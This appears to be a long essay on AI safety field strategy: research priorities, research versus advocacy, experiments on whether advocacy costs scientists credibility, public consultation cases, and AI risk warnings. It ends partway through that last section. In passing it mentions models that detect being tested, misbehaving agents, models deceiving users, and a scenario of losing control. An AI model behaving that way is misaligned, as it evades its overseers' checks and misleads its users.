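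A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again drew more than 100 people, this time from 13 countries. The committee had grown to 14 members and now included one from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies. The new edition still excluded policy research but added societal resilience as a fourth area, on the grounds that incidents were increasing and prevention alone had not been enough. This area includes research on patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The new edition also put more emphasis on cyberattacks, faked sexual images, models that anyone can download and modify, and models that can detect when they are being tested.

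Companies' needs clearly influenced the second edition. It came with a separate report on managing the risks of AI agents, which set out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The organisers said that agents had become a major focus of the industry and that worries about agents' reliability were holding back sales and adoption. Companies have a stronger reason to pay for that kind of safety research than for research that might show they should not release a product.

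The second edition also regrouped its technical topics under headings that a minister would recognise, including child safety, mental health, biological weapons and loss of control. It was broader in this respect than the 2026 International AI Safety Report, although the two shared some leading contributors.

The 2026 contributors reported a high level of agreement on priorities, but said that not all of them agreed on how to rank the research objectives. This disagreement is important because almost any researcher can endorse a list that includes their own subject, while ranking the topics would mean telling some researchers that their work matters less. The Singapore documents are therefore good evidence of which topics companies, governments and academics from rival countries accept as legitimate, but are less helpful to a funder who can afford only a few.

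### More research or more advocacy?

The second Singapore document also conceded that a lack of scientific progress may not be the main obstacle to managing AI's risks. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's incidents and known how to prevent them, but companies had too little incentive to act. Some campaigners see this as a reason to move people out of research.

The best-known version of their argument comes from the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, who writes online as Mass_Driver. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) and related essays estimated that the United States had about three researchers for every advocate in AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should control AI. The detailed count was 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to one, based mainly on job titles from organisations' websites and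 LinkedIn. It excluded technical safety researchers, government employees and most professors, so it does not describe AI safety as a whole.

The count is rough. Mass_Driver did not publish the list of names and left out the ten people at the Center for AI Policy, who had trouble getting funding and expected to lose their jobs. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to about 3.1 to one. Mass_Driver also tried allowing for researchers who spend some of their time talking to officials, and still got nearly three to one. The imbalance is probably real, though Mass_Driver was an advocate who needed funding.

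It is harder to say whether this is a mistake. Mass_Driver compares governance researchers to surveyors on a building site. A full-time surveyor is worth having when there are a thousand builders, because a good plan helps all of them, but if there are only two builders, it would be better for both to put up walls. On this view, research is useful only if advocates take it to politicians, and the field's advocates, who number fewer than 60, are too few to use what the researchers produce. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the overview of these essays, accepts that a new field needs some abstract research but says this task is largely complete.

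The comparison does not hold for every kind of work. A barrister may speak in court for one day after other people have spent months preparing the case, but that is no reason for the firm to employ more barristers than researchers. A ratio can't show what one more advocate would achieve. Estimating that would require knowing how often good proposals fail because no politician has heard of them, and how often because politicians disagree with them.

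In an essay, CeSIA's head calls for at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three, while acknowledging a stake in the answer. The essay's main evidence is that companies don't use the methods they already have. The non-profit SaferAI rated companies on how they manage risk, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was only 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would score 59 per cent. Advocates can point out that closing the gap between 35 and 59 needs no new ideas. But no company has yet shown how to earn the other 41 points, which is an argument for research.

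The best argument for doing research first is that a danger can be clear when the remedy is not. A paper that leads nowhere wastes some time and money, but a badly designed law may last for decades and make it harder to pass a better one. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to advanced AI, and by 2023 he supported some policies, but only tentatively. Moving researchers into advocacy could also lose more than it gains, because someone who is good at experiments may be poor at persuading a senator. Advocates also need evidence to show people. CeSIA's head uses one experiment on misbehaving AI agents in every presentation to policymakers, and says earlier demonstrations were less convincing.

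Mass_Driver answers that radical uncertainty suits a field only at its very beginning, and that researchers now know enough to say a company should have to consult an outside party, such as an auditor or insurer, before it releases a model that cost a billion dollars. That is a modest proposal, and uncertainty about AI's future is a weak argument against it. But Mass_Driver also says that any of a wide range of regulations would be better than none. Whether this is true depends on the details of each law, which governance researchers study.

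The two advocates also disagree about whether companies will adopt safety techniques voluntarily. Mass_Driver has no complaint about technical research and expects companies to adopt most good techniques soon after someone invents them. In that case, technical research can reduce risk without any help from politicians, and only governance research is overstaffed. CeSIA's head says companies neglect even cheap measures that have been available for years. If that is right, new techniques may also go unused until a law requires them, and the case for advocacy is much stronger.

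Some of the field's leaders already say they favour advocacy. The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees at a small meeting for leaders in February 2026, and according to CeSIA's head, they put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Readers commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that such a group selects for people who are very worried about AI. Another complained that the organisers had given guests memos arguing for particular priorities before asking for their views.

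The surveys of technical experts could not have produced the same answer, because they offered only technical research to choose from.

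## Does speaking out cost researchers their credibility?

Supporters of moving researchers into advocacy assume that people will still believe researchers who argue for laws. Many scientists worry that backing a policy will make a researcher look like a campaigner, and that listeners will then discount the research too. Over the past decade or so, psychologists and communication scholars have tested whether this happens in experiments, mostly about climate science.

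The experiments cover three kinds of speaking out, and the public may react differently to each. A climate scientist can warn of a danger, for example by saying that heatwaves will become more common. She can endorse a policy, such as a limit on emissions from power stations. She can also show allegiance to a party, by backing a candidate or repeating one side's views on a range of issues.

Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, described four roles for scientists in a 2007 book. A pure scientist only supplies facts, a science arbiter only answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for a particular choice, and an honest broker sets out a range of policies for others to choose from.

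Most people seem fairly comfortable with advocacy by scientists when pollsters ask them directly. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 74 per cent of Americans and 70 per cent of Germans said climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. But support depends on the question asked. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites another survey, in which only 51 per cent of Americans (67 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans) wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. People may also approve of advocacy in general but trust a particular scientist less for engaging in it, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

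### Warnings and policy endorsements

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed American adults (1,235 of them, according to IFLScience) a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. The biography described him as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station.

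In every version, Wilson was promoting an interview he had given, and only its subject changed. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists the six subjects. In three versions, Wilson discussed a recent finding, the risks of climate change, or the pros and cons of several policies. In the other three, he called for action in general, for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants, or for more nuclear power plants.

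Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power plants, and Eos, a magazine of earth science news, described even that loss as slight. He lost none when he called for limits on coal plants, which are just as specific, so the press release's suggestion that Americans object when a scientist endorses something specific doesn't quite fit. A better explanation may be that nuclear power was more controversial, but one controversial policy is weak evidence for a general rule.

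Wilson's advocacy was also very mild. One of Kotcher's colleagues pointed out in The Conversation that participants never saw the interview, only a post that would be easy to scroll past. Participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything.

Thürmer and colleagues describe a later experiment in which climate scientists wrote opinion articles. Scientists who suggested education campaigns were seen as more credible than those who only gave information, but scientists who called for regulation were not.

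Scientists' credibility can change even when they only give information about risks. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) cites research in which giving information about the risks of marijuana changed scientists' credibility, and the change depended on the audience's politics. Information about climate risks had no such effect.

Van Sebille and colleagues tested Pielke's roles. They took a real article about paved and green gardens from a Dutch question-and-answer website and credited it to an invented professor, Ben van Weel. As a science arbiter, van Weel explained that plants cool a city more than paving does. As an issue advocate, he also told readers to remove their garden tiles, called for government action and said he had removed his own tiles. Each of 996 Dutch adults read one version, illustrated with either a bar chart or a photograph, and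 rated van Weel's competence, integrity and goodwill.

Readers rated the advocate slightly higher. If advocacy had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 such experiments. The difference was still small. The average ratings were all between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and the published statistics imply a gap of roughly a sixth of a point. The clearest gain was in how sensitive van Weel seemed, while readers thought the advocate and the arbiter were about equally expert.

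Van Weel's advocacy did not make readers more willing to act. People with gardens felt about equally called to make them greener whichever text they had read, apart from a small difference among those whose gardens were already mostly green. Those with mostly tiled gardens, who had the most to change, felt slightly more called to act after reading the neutral text, though this could easily be chance.

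Advocacy may not have caused the gain in credibility. The advocating text was also more personal, and readers may have liked the scientist for digging up his own patio, regardless of his views on government policy. The effect also varied among readers. Those who were less worried about climate change tended to trust the advocate less than the arbiter, while more worried readers tended to trust the advocate more. Few people object strongly to garden plants, and van Sebille and colleagues expect that a more divisive subject could turn the gain into a loss. They cite *Controversy matters*, a 2017 study on which Kotcher also worked, as evidence that it is advocacy for very specific or highly controversial policies that damages scientists' credibility.

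### Marches and arrests

Scientists can also support a policy by marching or breaking the law. Dablander and colleagues gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In one version, only ordinary citizens took part. In the others, an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, either endorsed or joined the protest. Some respondents read about a legal march and others about a blockade that ended in arrests.

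Fraser's involvement made no difference to how much people trusted environmental scientists in general. The results were about 38 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is very strong evidence. The evidence about trust in Fraser himself was much weaker, with a ratio of less than two. His involvement also didn't change people's views on drilling or how much of a possible $100 prize they gave to environmental charities. But many participants may hardly have noticed him, since only 29 per cent of those who read about him mentioned a scientist's involvement when describing the article.

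Thürmer and colleagues did find some loss of credibility. They asked Americans to read profiles of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist, and rate both. In their first experiment, with 491 people, the activist went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave interviews and public lectures. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 on average, against 5.65 for the other scientist, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. They also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with the two scientists about equally.

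The second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist arrested for trying to block a freight train with one who taught, did research and organised lectures. Readers rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, which is well above the middle of the scale but 0.54 standard deviations below the other scientist's 8.15. They also trusted the arrested scientist's research field less, by 0.25 standard deviations, and were less inclined to change their own behaviour. The losses were largest among people who already had little trust in science, who are presumably the people an activist would most like to persuade.

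Thürmer and colleagues think earlier experiments missed this cost because they compared one kind of advocate with another and included no scientist who stayed out of politics. This explains the result on Fraser himself well, since he always either endorsed the protest or took part. It explains the result on trust in environmental scientists generally less well, because Dablander and colleagues included a version of the article with no scientist in the protest.

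The difference may instead come from how Thürmer and colleagues set up their comparison. Their participants read both profiles, one after the other, which draws attention to the contrast. In the first experiment the activist also said there was no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Some readers may have been reacting to that statement more than to the rallies. People rarely encounter two such scientists side by side in ordinary life, so the loss of credibility there could well be smaller.

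### Party allegiance

The costs are clearer when scientists take sides between political parties. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) first checked how common this is. Of 97,737 American academics on Twitter, 44 per cent took a side at least once between 2016 and 2022 on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality. Only 7 per cent of American users who were not academics did so.

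Alabrese and colleagues then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented scientists whose politics were visible from posts based on real tweets. The politically neutral scientists were the most credible, and the penalty grew with the strength of the posts in both directions:

| Scientist's apparent politics | Loss of credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Fall in willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
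|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

The main findings held up in a second sample of 2,000 people. But these are averages, and much of the penalty came from people whose politics differed from the scientist's. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning scientists about as much as neutral ones and trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred a moderately Republican scientist. A researcher who posts only for people who already agree may therefore not notice a penalty.

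Journalists, who decide which scientists the public hears from, responded similarly. When Alabrese and colleagues asked 135 journalists to rate the profiles, the journalists rated Republican scientists 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones. They rated Democratic scientists 5 per cent less credible, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Many of these journalists were liberal, which probably explains why the gap was larger for Republicans.

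Kotcher's team did not test openly partisan statements, so its results are compatible with those of Alabrese and colleagues, who contrast the two. But endorsing a policy can be hard to distinguish from partisanship. Alabrese and colleagues included climate action among the five topics on which they measured political expression, so a post like Wilson's might now signal party affiliation. In another test, they found that Republicans trusted economists less for sharing research with a left-leaning message, even when nothing indicated the economists' own politics.

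Zhang (2023) studied an explicit endorsement by telling some Americans, but not others, that the journal *Nature* had backed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Donald Trump's supporters trusted both *Nature* and scientists in general less after hearing this, while Biden supporters' trust in both hardly changed. There was also little evidence that the endorsement changed people's opinions of the candidates.

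A march for science can have a similar effect if people see it as partisan. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey that researchers ran just before and after the March for Science rallies of 2017, early in Trump's first term. Liberals' attitudes towards scientists improved and conservatives' got worse. The survey is a useful check on the experiments because the rallies were real events covered in the news, although other news that week could have contributed to the change.

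### What scientists fear

Scientists seem to overestimate the penalty for political posts. When Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict it, their predictions were too high. The scientists thought it more acceptable to give opinions within their own expertise than outside it, and many said they hesitated to post about politics at all.

Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 people who worked in climate science, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain, to study the reasons for such caution. Some feared that advocacy would make their research look biased, as if they had worked backwards from a political conclusion. Others worried about abusing their authority, because an audience can't easily tell when a climate scientist has strayed into economics.

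Some interviewees thought scientists had a duty to speak out. One compared a silent climate scientist to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient they have cancer. Another had kept quiet on certain topics and found that people took the silence as support for the other side.

Researchers are often advised to make clear when they are speaking as private citizens, and Thürmer and colleagues suggest this as one option for scientists who want to protest. Messling's interviewees found that it didn't work very well, because audiences still saw them as experts. One said that journalists had invited the scientist, not "a random citizen they pick off the street".

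The interviewees mainly feared how other scientists would react. Colleagues review a researcher's papers and judge whether the work is sound, so even a suspicion of bias on their part could damage the researcher's career. One interviewee recalled a senior researcher publicly accusing him and his friends, though not by name, of seeking fame and not knowing what they were talking about. Many of the younger scientists wanted to do more advocacy but feared for their careers, and some were willing to wait until they had made their reputations.

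These interviews identify fears but can't show how common they are, because the researchers found participants partly through other interviewees' recommendations. The interviews also date from 2018, before much of the recent wave of civil disobedience by scientists.

### From climate scientists to AI researchers

*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on climate advocacy and concludes that its effects depend on the scientist, the audience, the type of advocacy and the political setting. Lancaster University's announcement of the review, *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, says there is no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines credibility, trust or support for climate action. The effects researchers did find were mostly modest.

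This could mean that advocacy never matters much, or that it helps in some cases and hurts in others. The experiments fit the second reading better, since van Weel gained a little from his garden while the arrested scientist lost about half a standard deviation. Finnerty and colleagues wrote a narrative review, meaning they interpreted the studies without combining the numbers into one estimate. Four of the six reviewers had also worked on either the drilling experiment or the interviews, so they were partly judging their own research.

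The experiments have several weaknesses. Nearly all of the scientists were invented, so readers knew only what was on the page. A well-known researcher with a long record might lose less credibility from a single controversial statement, or might have more to lose. Participants usually read one text and answered questions straight away, so the experiments offer little evidence about what happens when the same person appears on the news every month for years. American audiences are also unusually divided over science and the environment, so researchers elsewhere may lose less credibility.

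None of these experiments used an AI researcher, and Finnerty and colleagues reviewed only climate and environmental advocacy, so applying the results to AI safety involves some guesswork. Alabrese and colleagues found that a scientist's discipline made no significant difference to credibility, which gives mild support for generalising. But they also found that people trusted senior scientists and those at highly ranked institutions more, and a young field has fewer of these.

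AI safety researchers may also be more exposed to charges of hypocrisy. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research in which climate scientists lost a lot of credibility when readers heard about their large carbon footprints. People might react the same way to a researcher who warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic while working for a company that builds it. But a researcher who gave up a well-paid job over the same worry might gain credibility, as van Weel may have done by removing his tiles. These studies did not test either case.

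Warnings about distant dangers could be riskier for a scientist's reputation than warnings about present ones. Alabrese and colleagues draw on an economic model in which people distrust a source that contradicts what they already believe, especially if they can't easily check later whether the source was right. People can soon check a forecast of next summer's temperatures, but they can't check an estimate of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction this century in time to help the reputation of the researcher who made it. If the model is correct, researchers who make such claims to a sceptical audience should expect a larger penalty than Wilson's.

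The largest gap in the evidence is how scientists judge an outspoken colleague's research. The experiments measured only the opinions of the general public and, in one case, journalists. The survey of 128 scientists came closest, but it covered what they expected the public to think. The gap may not matter much for an established field, because its professors already have their posts. A young field still needs the approval of scientists in neighbouring fields, and the cryobiologists' treatment of cryonics suggests that such scientists can be far harsher than the public about publicity they dislike.

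Researchers could fairly easily test whether speaking out harms credibility. They could send computer scientists the same paper or job application, with a biography that mentions a protest, a newspaper article or neither, and compare the ratings. The job application would probably be more informative, because appointment committees know who the applicants are, while machine-learning conferences usually hide authors' names from reviewers, which gives outspoken researchers some protection.

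## Should a field inform the public, consult it or mobilise it?

Researchers who speak in public have to decide what they want from their audience. They can inform people about their findings, consult them about what to do, or mobilise them to put pressure on companies and governments. Informing makes most sense if people lack facts, and consulting if they have knowledge or values that the experts lack. Mobilising assumes that enough people already agree with the researchers but have no organised way to act.

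### The deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that the public doubts science out of ignorance and that information will remove the doubt. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, traces the model's influence in Britain to a 1985 Royal Society report, which described promoting public understanding of science as part of scientists' professional duty.

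If the model is right, people who know more about science should support it more. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, using 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included true-or-false questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses. After allowing for age, sex and education, they found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on knowledge had attitudes that were, on average, only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. General science knowledge predicted attitudes to science as a whole somewhat better (0.14), but had practically no relation to attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food. People who knew more about biology and genetics did have slightly more favourable views of GM food.

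Even the small link may not be an effect of knowledge, since people who like science probably learn more of it. Given the surveys, better science lessons probably wouldn't remove most opposition to a technology, though a good explanation may still change some people's minds.

People may also doubt scientists because the scientists have been wrong. The classic example comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In May 1986 rain left radioactive caesium on the hills. Officials first called the effects negligible, then on 20 June banned the movement and slaughter of sheep. They said the ban would last about three weeks, but after three weeks they extended it indefinitely. The scientists had expected the caesium to lock into the soil,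 as it does in lowland clay, but it stayed mobile in the acid peat of the hills, so the grass took it up and the sheep kept eating it.

The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about sheep. They fenced sheep into hillside plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would absorb the caesium. Farmers warned that animals used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

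The farmers also had older reasons for suspicion. They lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities had kept much about it secret. Wynne argues that people reasonably judge scientific advice partly by the record of the institutions behind it.

The last restrictions ended only in June 2012, after 26 years. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) describes how farmers had by then come to trust scientists from a local research institute who were open about what they didn't know. Many farmers also helped the teams that measured their animals. The farmers never regained much trust in central government.

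Wynne's study is strong evidence that outsiders can know things experts need, but the farmers' knowledge bore directly on the problem. Most people have no comparable knowledge of how to test an AI model. They do have a stake in the result and opinions about which risks are acceptable, and the general case for consulting the public has to rest mostly on those.

### Consulting people upstream

By 2000 British policymakers had largely stopped talking about public understanding and started talking about dialogue. Wilsdon and Willis thought the dialogue usually came too late and covered too little. They wanted scientists to move it "upstream", to a stage when a technology's direction was still open. People could then ask who would own the technology, who would benefit and what it was for, as well as whether it was safe.

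*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) sets out the usual reasons for consulting the public. The first is that consultation can lead to better decisions, because lay people sometimes know something relevant. The second is that people have a democratic right to be consulted, which matters most when a decision depends on values, since an expert's values are no more valid than anyone else's. The third is to gain the public's trust, because decisions that lack public support can lead to boycotts and confrontation.

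An organisation that consults the public because it believes people have a right to a say must be willing to drop its plan, but one that mainly wants enough trust to carry the plan out will see a meeting that rejects it as a failure. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014), in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, warn that institutions can use engagement "to gain trust for a predetermined approach". This danger is probably common. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who work on public participation in environmental decisions, and found that the main reasons for it were legal requirements and its usefulness to the organisers.

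Consulting the public earlier in a technology's development should help, because organisers have less to defend. But participants also have less to discuss, since nobody yet knows what the technology will do or which companies will sell it.

### GM Nation?

Britain's largest experiment with consultation, the GM Nation? debate of 2003, came fairly late in the dispute over GM crops. Campaigners had already attacked trial crops, and the "mad cow" crisis had damaged trust in official assurances about food. An advisory commission recommended a public debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The organisers began with nine workshops, eight of them for people with no involvement in the issue, so that the public's questions would shape the debate.

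The main debate ran for six weeks from 3 June. Anyone could attend the open meetings, which included six large, professionally run events and more than 600 local ones. About 20,000 people took part, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. Because people who choose to attend such meetings may not be typical of the public, the organisers also recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population. These recruits met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject for themselves, and then met again.

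Just Food reported that more than half of the participants opposed growing GM crops under any circumstances and 86 per cent did not want to eat GM food. The organisers concluded that attitudes hardened as people engaged more, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. The deficit model predicts the opposite. However, people who were already hostile may have engaged more, and the 77 recruits who answered the questionnaire twice were too few to settle the question.

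Soon after the debate, its official evaluators put the same attitude questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people to see how typical the participants had been. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) found that the open responses did not fully represent British opinion, much of which was ambivalent. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), 36 per cent of those surveyed opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and about two in five did neither. Yet 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79 per cent wanted regulators who were separate from government. The concerns raised at the meetings were widespread, but fewer people had made up their minds than the meetings suggested.

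Politicians did not always notice the difference. In March 2004 a Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, told the House of Commons that the debate had shown that 90 per cent of the public opposed commercial GM crops.

A parliamentary committee had already judged the debate a missed opportunity. *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) blamed the government for providing too little money and setting "an absurdly tight deadline". The economic study, the scientific review and the results of the official crop trials came out too late for participants to use them properly.

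On 9 March 2004, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the government opposed GM beet and oilseed rape as managed in the trials, but agreed in principle to one kind of GM maize, with conditions (Hansard, 2004). She based these decisions on the trials, which had measured effects on farmland wildlife. When Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been, she answered that the commission had always intended it as a way to explore people's concerns and questions, not as a referendum.

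Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence on policy to be minor. But three weeks after the announcement, Bayer, the only company with permission to grow the maize, abandoned it. According to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, the company said government constraints had made the maize uneconomic. Beckett had proposed statutory rules for keeping GM and other crops apart, and said the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for other farmers. Public unease may well have encouraged such rules, though it is hard to separate the effect of six weeks of meetings from that of years of protest.

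### Two geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, for example by spreading fine particles high in the atmosphere. Nobody was using the technology when researchers proposed their first outdoor experiments, so people could be consulted early in its development.

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon, one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The test could not have affected the climate. In 2011 Nick Pidgeon, who had helped evaluate GM Nation?, and his colleagues discussed it with a few dozen members of the public at workshops in three British cities. Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead as research, but very few were fully comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere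 to deal with climate change.

The research council that funded SPICE had also required an outside panel to review the project before any launch. After the review, the council postponed the test so that the team could consult interested groups further, and more than 50 organisations called for its cancellation. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in May 2012. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application by people connected with the project. Ownership of the technology was one of the issues Wilsdon and Willis had wanted people to raise at the start.

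Harvard's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) would have gone further and released a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up. The team first planned to test the equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing anything. Harvard had appointed an advisory committee, but nobody had consulted the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. In February 2021 the council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to object. The committee then recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew from the launch. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

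Neither SPICE nor Harvard's SCoPEx flew, although SPICE consulted members of the public before its launch date and SCoPEx did not consult the Saami. Earlier consultation might have spared Harvard an embarrassing cancellation, but it might not have saved the experiment, because the Saami Council objected to solar geoengineering itself. Scientists tended to defend the tests as physically harmless, but hardly anyone disputed that.

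### Asking the public about AI

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lottery to resemble the wider population. The members hear evidence from several sides, discuss it over several days and make recommendations. Choosing by lottery addresses the self-selection that distorted the GM Nation? figures, but an assembly involves far fewer people. The best-known attempts by AI companies to gather public views have used representative samples more often than long discussions.

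In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants voted online on one another's proposed rules but did not meet to discuss them. The resulting list had about half its content in common with the rules Anthropic already used, and put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list. It did not adopt the whole list for its products, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

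OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should answer contentious requests, then compared their preferences with its published rules. Participants mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of those they disagreed with. The exercise was closer to a survey than to deliberation because participants gave their judgements individually.

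Both exercises led to changes, whereas the evaluators could not confidently say that GM Nation? had done so. But the changes were small, and the companies set the questions and decided which answers to accept. They asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build more powerful systems or who should control them, so by Wilsdon and Willis's standard the consultation came well downstream.

### The case for mobilisation

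A consultation has only as much influence as its organisers allow. Beckett could thank the participants in GM Nation? and then decide on other grounds. The Saami Council, by contrast, helped to stop a flight within weeks, although nobody had invited it to comment. British shops had taken at least one GM food off their shelves years before ministers asked the public's opinion. Stilgoe and colleagues describe a case that helped scientists, in which science enthusiasts who had met in pubs, at festivals and online lobbied effectively over libel law and research funding.

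A field that wants to restrain large companies can use such cases to make a good argument for mobilising the public. The companies already have money and access to ministers, and a well-run citizens' panel gives its members neither. If researchers believe the danger is serious and most people would agree, organising those people may look more democratic than inviting 77 of them to a discussion.

Mobilising the public threatens a field's independence. Suppose a campaign has persuaded thousands of people to march against AI models that can deceive their users, and a safety researcher then finds that the latest models deceive people less than expected. The campaign has a reason to play down the finding, and a researcher who depends on the campaign for money or friends has a reason not to publish it. Outsiders will suspect that such findings are being played down or withheld even when they aren't.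 Officials can also discount the views of a mobilised public, much as Beckett told the Commons that people already engaged with GM crops were "generally much more hostile" than the rest.

One answer is for campaigners to mobilise people while researchers publish whatever they find. This division is more convincing when the two groups have different funders and staff. AI safety relies heavily on a few donors and on people who know one another well, so critics could easily see its researchers and campaigners as a single movement.

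## What do warnings about AI do to public opinion?

Campaigners trying to mobilise the public over AI have relied mainly on warnings. In March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, wanted governments to impose the pause if companies did not agree to one quickly, but no leading company paused.

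In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policies, so people who disagreed about policy could still sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with hundreds of researchers.

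In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed it, but the heads of those three companies did not.

Campaigners also turned to popular media. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until people lose control of them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours turned it into a YouTube video that got millions of views. That September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute also began paying online creators to make videos about AI's risks.

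Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried in 2025 to work out what AI safety videos achieve for their cost. They estimated how many minutes people had spent watching each channel, multiplied the total by three weights and divided the result by the channel's costs:

quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = (minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The weights represent how influential the viewers are, how faithfully the video conveys its message and how useful that message is for AI safety. Suppose a $10,000 video gets 200,000 minutes of viewing. If every weight is 1, the video scores 20 minutes per dollar, but an analyst who considers the viewers five times as influential would score it at 100. The weights are personal judgements, so the ranking of channels depends heavily on who chooses them. The measure also counts only attention, not whether viewers changed their minds or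 did anything afterwards.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Soon after the May 2023 statement, critics objected that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. A House of Lords committee also thought exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

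This distraction hypothesis could be true of individuals, institutions, or both. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it on individuals, in three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, a second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in a similar tone.

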